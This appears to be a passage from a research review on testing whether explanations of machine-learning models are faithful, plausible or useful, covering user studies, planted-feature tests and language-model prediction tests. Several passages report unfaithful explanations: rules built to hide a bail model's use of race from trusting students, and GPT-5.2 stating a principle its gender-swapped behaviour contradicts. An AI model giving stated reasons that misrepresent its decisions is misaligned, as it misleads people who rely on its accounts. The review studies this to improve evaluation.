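Delaney and colleagues treat the edits as the ground truth for human counterfactual explanations, but correcting an image is not the same as explaining a model. Anyone who knows what a 5 looks like can fix a badly written one without knowing why the network read it as a 3. The students also apparently couldn't check when the network's answer changed. If you want to be sure of crossing a boundary you can't see, it makes sense to go well past it. An adviser who doesn't know the lender's threshold might tell the refused applicant to aim for an income of 50, while a search that can query the model stops at 35. This could explain why even the students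 trying to make small changes made larger ones than most of the methods did.

"It has no rotor blades" is a natural way to explain why somebody mistook a helicopter for a mushroom, so the edits may well show what sort of explanation people would give one another. But it is only a guess about why the network made the error. If the real cause was a few stray pixels, the barely visible change would be more informative. The students also didn't rate any counterfactuals, so the experiment doesn't show which kind they would rather receive.

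### Learning from counterfactuals in a game

Kuhl and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals help people learn how a model behaves. In their online game, the Alien Zoo, players feed a pack of aliens up to six leaves from each of five plants. A model then multiplies the pack's size by a number between 0 and 2. Under the hidden rule, leaves from plant 2 make the pack grow only if the meal also includes one or two leaves from plant 4 or at least four from plant 5.

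Players had 12 rounds, and after every second round the game showed them meals that would have worked better. One group saw the closest counterfactuals, while the other saw only counterfactuals from the training data, which the researchers expected to teach players more about the data. They recruited 100 people and excluded 26, mostly for signs of inattention, which left 40 in the closest group and 34 in the training-data group.

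The closest counterfactuals worked better. The groups' packs differed significantly in the last two rounds:

| Round | Effect size (Cohen's d) | Printed t | t that fits the other figures | Printed p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.693 | 4.040 | 2.530 | 0.012 |
| 12 | 1.101 | 2.530 | 4.040 | below 0.001 |

Cohen's d is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.8 or more large. The paper seems to have swapped the two t values, since the larger t should go with the larger effect and the smaller p. The p of 0.012 for a t of 2.53 is not corrected for comparing the groups in 12 rounds. The usual correction would raise it to about 0.14, so only the result for round 12 is secure. Averaged over the whole game, the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.112).

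Pack size is also cumulative. A player who finds the rule early can keep doubling the pack, so a few successful players could account for much of the gap at the end.

Players did not seem to notice any difference in quality. The closest group rated the feedback's helpfulness at 3.70 on a five-point scale, and the training-data group rated it at 3.64. When asked which plants mattered, the training-data group got 3.21 out of 5 right and the closest group got 2.85, while guessing would give 2.5. Only the training-data group did significantly better than guessing, but the two groups did not differ significantly, so the result isn't good evidence that training examples taught the rule better.

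Kuhl and colleagues suggest that players found the closest counterfactuals more plausible because they resembled the players' own choices. They also mention that a near miss may be motivating and that larger changes may be harder to take in. They did not ask players how plausible the counterfactuals were, so the experiment can't confirm the first suggestion. Small changes may also make it easier to identify a cause. A player who feeds the pack only plant 2 and learns that one leaf from plant 4 would have helped can tell which change mattered, but not if the better meal also has different amounts of plants 1, 3 and 5.

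The game is an unusual test of nearness to the data. The full dataset contained every possible meal equally often, so no meal was more typical than another. The researchers made the two kinds of counterfactual differ by training the model on a random sample that covered at most a third of the meals. A closest counterfactual could therefore be an ordinary meal that was missing from the training data by chance. The result shows that restricting counterfactuals to training examples can make them less useful, but it doesn't show how people would respond to unrealistic ones, such as a house with 2.312 rooms.

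### Why the two experiments favor different proxies

Delaney and colleagues' results seem to support nearness to a prototype, while Kuhl and colleagues' seem to support closeness to the original. But the two experiments had little in common:

| | Edited images | Alien Zoo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' task | Correct an image when they know the right answer | Discover a rule from feedback |
| Prior knowledge | Familiar digits and objects | None about the plants |
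| Main measurement | Computed properties of the edits | Size of the pack |

Prior knowledge probably matters most. People know what a typical 5 looks like, so they can aim for one and recognize it, but nobody knows what a typical alien meal is, and a player can't tell whether a suggested meal comes from the training data. This fits Connell and Keane's view that a scenario is plausible when it agrees with what a person already knows. Without such knowledge, people may have little to compare a counterfactual with except their own last choice.

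Small changes are also easier to see in a list of five numbers than in an image, so a player can learn about the game from the closest counterfactual, while a person viewing an image may learn nothing from one.

Both results could hold for the same model. A loan officer who has seen thousands of applications might find a counterfactual odd if it describes an unusual customer. A first-time applicant might learn more from a small change to their own figures. Neither experiment tested whether knowledge makes this difference, because each involved only one level of knowledge.

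People can also like explanations without learning much from them. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), participants were more satisfied with counterfactuals than with explanations that stated causes (d = 0.76). But Delaney and colleagues describe a study by van der Waa and colleagues in which counterfactuals from a simulated insulin app did not help people predict its advice, and people followed the advice even when it was wrong. Domnich and colleagues describe a study by Wang and Yin in which counterfactuals did improve people's predictions of a model's decisions, but did not reliably increase their trust in it. A metric that matched satisfaction perfectly could therefore still give high scores to explanations that teach people very little.

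## Tests whose result is not fixed in advance

A test of an explanation method avoids circularity if it meets two conditions. First, the method's design must not settle the result in advance, so that bad explanations would probably do badly. Second, researchers must be able to check the result against a known answer, or the result must matter in itself. Scoring a distance-minimizing search on distance fails the first condition. Scoring it on density meets the first but fails the second, because nobody knows what density a good explanation should have, and no applicant cares about density for its own sake.

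Researchers can meet both conditions with four main kinds of test, which support different claims. They can ask people to rate explanations, plant a known reason in a model and check whether the explanation reveals it, have someone use the explanation to predict the model's behavior, or measure whether explanations help people with a task.

### Ratings by people

Ratings directly test whether an explanation is plausible if the raters resemble the intended readers. They can't support a claim about faithfulness, because false explanations can convince people too.

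*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) demonstrated this with a model for bail decisions. The researchers asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant such a model should and should not use. The students most wanted it to leave out race and gender, and to include earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using if-then rules so that they could also show it to people directly. They generated three explanations, each a different, simpler-looking set of rules that matched the model's decisions 97% to 99% of the time. In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

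| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four facts | Included | Included | 10% |
| Explanation with none of them | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Explanation with only the desired facts | Left out | Included | 88% |

About ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap between 9.1% and 88%. The researchers had even warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

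The misleading rules work for the same reason as the savings rule for the lender's model. Other facts in the files are correlated with race and gender, so rules that never mention either can reproduce nearly all the decisions. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can mislead in this way even with perfect fidelity. The remaining six students used an interactive tool to explore several explanations of the model, and only one trusted the model.

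Ratings can also be a poor guide to which explanations help people. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed people photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content was above a certain level. The AI was right 75% of the time and explained its answers with either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognized. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, people used the AI's advice to judge the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw explanations.

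| | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predicting the AI: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Own judgement: trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Own judgement: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Own judgement: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's answers trusted it more when it showed similar meals, while people who made their own judgements trusted it more when it listed ingredients. But the ingredient lists left them less able to catch the AI's mistakes. The differences in trust are small, though Buçinca and colleagues got the same main results when they repeated both experiments. They suspect the preference reversed because people have to study the explanation to predict the AI, but can judge a meal with less effort by skipping the explanation and taking the AI's advice.

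### Models with a known reason

Researchers can test faithfulness more directly by building a model whose reason for its answers they know. In the hint experiments, they also plant a known cause, but in the question rather than in the model.

It is hard to be sure what a model relies on. If every cancer scan in a dataset has a timestamp, the model may use the timestamp, but it may also recognize the cancer. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solve this by scrambling the labels. They took photographs of two similar bird species and flipped each label with a probability of 50%, so that the bird no longer gave any information about the label. They then altered only the images with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of the picture. A model that ignores the alteration should be right only about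 half the time, so one with an accuracy above 95% must be using it.

A faithful attribution should then give nearly all its weight to the altered region. The score is

share of attribution = Σ |sᵢ| over the altered region / Σ |sᵢ| over the whole image

where sᵢ is the number that the method assigns to pixel i. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 models, of which 70% passed the accuracy threshold, and tested five attribution methods on those. None consistently came close to 100%. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% when the altered region covered 40% of the image. Random numbers would have scored about 40%. The methods often found a watermark when it was present but missed the region where its absence had led to a negative answer.

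They also tested text models on beer reviews with random labels, changing every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A network with an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight when combining them, classified over 97% of the reviews correctly. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, so the weights gave almost no sign of what the model was using. Models that select words before classifying did much better, but when only half of each review had informative articles, they sometimes selected articles from the other half.

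Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers do a "dry run" before explaining a real model, by training a separate model that has to use a known feature and checking that their explanation method finds it.

### Known reasons for free-text explanations

Free-text explanations need a different approach because they have no numbers to add up. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) edits what a language model treats as true. One model treats Berlin as the capital of France, and another treats London as the capital. Both answer "No" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is therefore faithful to the first model and unfaithful to the second.

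This setup, called Causal Diagnosticity, tests faithfulness metrics and not explanation methods. The researchers take one edited model and have a metric score both explanations. Diagnosticity, which *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) introduced for attributions, is the probability that the more faithful explanation gets the higher score:

D(F) = P( F(u) > F(v) | u is more faithful than v )

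Here F is the metric, and u and v are the two explanations. A metric that assigned random numbers would score 0.5.

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on two fairly small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with four kinds of question. No metric was significantly better than chance on every task with both models. The most reliable metric rewords the start of the reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same. It scored between 0.509 and 0.609 across the eight combinations of model and task, but was significantly better than chance in only five. On fact-checking questions, the ellipsis test, which replaces the reasoning with dots, scored 0.824 for Qwen but 0.280 for Gemma, which means that with Gemma it usually gave the false explanation the higher score. This weakens some of the evidence in Zaman and Srivastava's defence of incomplete chains of thought, because that evidence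 relies on the ellipsis test.

Two metrics that give only a verdict of faithful or unfaithful scored between 0 and 0.08. These scores exaggerate how poorly the metrics perform, because the formula counts a tie as a failure and such metrics usually give both explanations the same verdict. Verdicts chosen by coin flip would score only 0.25. When the researchers replaced the ellipsis test's verdict with a graded score, its result for Qwen on fact-checking rose from 0.008 to 0.824.

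The test also assumes that the edits worked. In the main experiments, the researchers edited a model by stating the new fact in its prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves or generated them separately. To check the edits, they measured whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable to the model than the other one. It nearly always was for fact-checking, but it was less than half the time for a task about analogies between capital cities. The results for that task are therefore weak evidence about the metrics, because the "faithful" explanation may not have been faithful.

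### Whether planted cases resemble natural ones

A planted reason is usually a single feature that predicts the answer perfectly. An ordinary model probably combines many weak, overlapping clues, so a method that finds a planted watermark might still miss a natural bias. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because if a method can't find the only feature that a model uses, there is little reason to trust it with a more complicated model.

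When the test is more natural, the right answer is less certain. Zhou and colleagues repeated their experiment while keeping each original label with a probability r between 0.5 and 1. The bird then also helps predict the label, so the model may use both the bird and the watermark. Under the Shapley rule, the principle of fair division behind SHAP, the watermark should get at least 1.5 − r of the credit if the model is perfect. When r is 0.8, any share from 70% to 100% is acceptable. SHAP roughly followed this pattern for watermarks but not for the other alterations.

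### Predicting what the model will do

In a prediction test, a person studies some of a model's decisions and their explanations, then predicts its output for other inputs. These tests work on ordinary models because researchers can always run the model to check the predictions.

The details matter a great deal. LIME, for example, reports a predicted probability, so anyone who sees its explanation of a case already knows the likely answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore combined four safeguards:

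- Participants in the main prediction task never saw explanations of the cases they had to predict.
- The researchers compared their accuracy with what they had achieved after seeing the same examples unexplained.
- The model was right on half the cases and wrong on the other half, so guessing the true answer didn't help.
- Participants had to predict every case, including those that the explanations did not cover.

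In a second task, participants saw an explanation of one case and predicted the model's output for an altered version of it. The study collected more than 2,100 predictions from 32 students about models that classified film reviews and incomes. Of the five explanation methods, LIME raised the students' accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points (p = 0.014), and explanations that pointed to a similar typical case raised accuracy on altered cases by 10 points (p = 0.032). No other result among the 20 comparisons was significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The students' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it helped them.

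Each student in that study made predictions first without explanations and then with them, so practice could have affected the results. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used separate groups instead, and analysed data from 723 of the 1,150 people recruited. Participants studied images with the model's answers, and most groups also saw heatmaps. They then predicted the model's answers to new images shown without heatmaps. One group studied heatmaps unrelated to the model, in case any picture at all made people pay more attention.

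Heatmaps helped in two of three settings. For a model that told huskies from wolves by the background, people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps ended up correctly predicting 84% of its answers, compared with 63% for people without heatmaps. Some methods also helped with a model that classified leaves, but none helped with a model that often confused two species of fox. The irrelevant heatmaps didn't help in any setting.

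Scores from deletion tests did not predict which methods would be useful, and some of the best-scoring methods were among the least useful. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps failed for the foxes because they show which parts of an image influenced the model but not which features of those parts mattered. If an ear is highlighted, the viewer can't tell whether its length or its shape mattered.

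*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for a broad class of methods, two models can have the same attribution for an input and behave completely differently when the input changes. So if SHAP gives the applicant's income −10, a higher income wouldn't necessarily raise the score. It would in the lender's model, but another model with the same attribution might give the same score to incomes of 30 and 35.

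### Prediction tests for language models

Recent studies mostly use language models as the predictors, which makes it possible to test thousands of cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested the explanations that 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave for their own decisions about subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. Five other models predicted what each would decide about a similar case, with and without its explanation of the original decision. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

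gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it closes 0.06 of the 0.20 gap to perfect accuracy, a gain of 30%. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Averaged by topic, they were highest for diabetes (43%) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6%). Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men, with the explanation that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures", but made the car swerve when the researchers swapped the genders of the people at risk.

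People may benefit from explanations much less than language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. With GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. When language models did the same task, explanations raised their accuracy by about 15 to 30 percentage points, depending on the model. On the questions that people also answered, a language model's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only 60% of the time. Using a language model in place of a person therefore requires another bridging assumption, that its results carry over to people, and this study gives that assumption little support.

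The results also depend on the questions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used open-ended prompts on which models had behaved unusually or made mistakes. On these prompts, explanations from two ordinary models helped none of the five predictors. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because their confident, specific claims about what would change the model's behaviour were often wrong.

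### Correct predictions from an unfaithful explanation

An explanation can help people predict a model without describing how it works, as the savings rule would for the lender's ordinary applicants. It may also help because it contains useful facts about the subject. A text that explains why chest pain suggests heart disease can help a reader predict any competent model's diagnosis, even if that model is unrelated to the text.

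*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measured this effect by replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. For the Gemma 3 models, it was 35.0% and 33.2%. Most of the gain therefore doesn't require information specific to the model. The remaining difference was small but consistent across all five model families, and it is the better evidence of faithfulness. It may understate faithfulness, since two models can reach the same answer in the same way, which would make the borrowed explanation partly faithful too.

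*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports that chains of thought from Llama 3 raised a predictor's accuracy by 24.0 percentage points when it predicted Llama's own answers, and by 18.2 points on average when it predicted other models' answers. The questions were about short passages, and the reasoning often pointed out what the passage said. Naming the most influential sentence in a fixed template improved predictions of Llama's answers by 16.9 points, but a more fluent explanation that a language model wrote from the same kind of evidence improved them by only 1.7 points.

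Changing a model's stated reasons can test whether it relies on them. Suppose a language model writes "income minus debt is 20, which is below 25" and refuses a loan. The refusal follows from the reasoning, but the model might have refused because of the postcode. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) requires a further step, which here would mean changing the 20 to 30 and checking whether the model now approves the loan. If it still refuses, the stated calculation didn't determine its decision.

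Prediction tests could also become targets for optimization. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes training language models to write explanations that let an outside predictor infer their behaviour. Success on new inputs would still be an achievement, because the model's actual behaviour determines whether a prediction is correct. But such training could also reward explanations for giving useful facts about the subject or for suiting one particular predictor, so a high score would be weaker evidence of faithfulness than it is now.

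### Whether people decide better

Task tests measure whether people make better decisions with an explanation, which matters whatever the explanation reveals about the model. In the meal experiment, people judged 46% of meals correctly on their own, 68% with the AI's advice and 74% with advice and explanations. The last improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the analysis seems to have treated 2,016 answers as independent when only 84 people gave them. Only 19 of those people received advice without explanations, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

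Better decisions don't show that an explanation is faithful. The AI in this experiment was simulated, so the explanations improved people's decisions without describing any real model's reasoning. A list of ingredients helps people estimate fat content no matter where the list comes from. Sun therefore treats utility (whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals) as separate from both plausibility and faithfulness.

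If explanations make no difference to people's decisions, there are several possible reasons. The explanations may be bad, or people may not have read them. The advice alone may have been enough, or the study may have been too small. Opposite effects can also cancel out. The two types of explanation for meals did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but we can calculate roughly what each achieved from the share of correct advice:

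similar meals: 0.75 × 0.78 + 0.25 × 0.63 = 0.74

ingredients: 0.75 × 0.81 + 0.25 × 0.48 = 0.73

A researcher who looked only at these totals would have missed a difference of 15 percentage points in the cases where the AI was wrong. Task studies should therefore report results separately for correct and incorrect advice, and record whether people looked at the explanation.

### A protocol for a new counterfactual method

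Suppose a team has built a search for counterfactuals that are both close to the applicant and typical of the data. They claim that it explains the lender's refusals better than the basic search does. They could test the claim as follows:

1. **Write down the claims.** Before collecting data, the team states separately whether the counterfactuals are supposed to be faithful, plausible or useful, and which result would count against each claim.
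2. **Check the software.** They measure validity, distance, density and speed, and report these only as evidence that the search works.
3. **Plant different reasons.** They build three lending models. One uses income minus debt, another uses income alone, and the third uses income minus debt but also refuses postcodes ending in 7. Participants see five counterfactuals from one model and choose which of the three rules it follows. Guessing would be right a third of the time.
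4. **Test prediction.** New participants study ten refused applicants and then predict the real model's decisions on twenty others, without explanations. Half of these decisions should be ones that people would not expect. Separate groups see no counterfactuals, those from the basic search, those from the new method, or those that the new method produced for a different model that refused the same ten applicants.
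5. **Ask for ratings.** People who have been refused loans compare counterfactuals without knowing which method produced them. The team reports the result as plausibility and nothing more.
6. **Test a task.** Participants play refused applicants who have a year to improve their finances. They choose how much to earn and repay within set limits, and the model then decides whether they get the loan.

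If step 3 planted a model that uses only the postcode and checked whether the counterfactuals change the postcode, no method could fail, because every valid counterfactual for that model has to change it. Whether readers can work out the rule is not fixed in advance. A method that adds realistic but irrelevant changes, as REVISE can, might well lead them to the wrong rule.

The borrowed counterfactuals in step 4 show how much of any improvement comes from general information about lending. If they help as much as the new method's counterfactuals for the real model, this step gives no evidence that the method reveals anything specific about that model.

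Step 4 also needs enough people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%, each group needs about 350 independent predictions. Twenty predictions from one person are not independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.1, each group needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many predictions, or about 1,020 from 51 people.

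The task in step 6 measures the value of advice, so its result can differ from the others for good reasons. If the real model had the postcode rule, a counterfactual in which Ben moves house would help people identify the rule in step 3, but it would be useless to a participant who can change only income and debt. A counterfactual with a much higher income than Ana needs could get her the loan but give her a false idea of the threshold.
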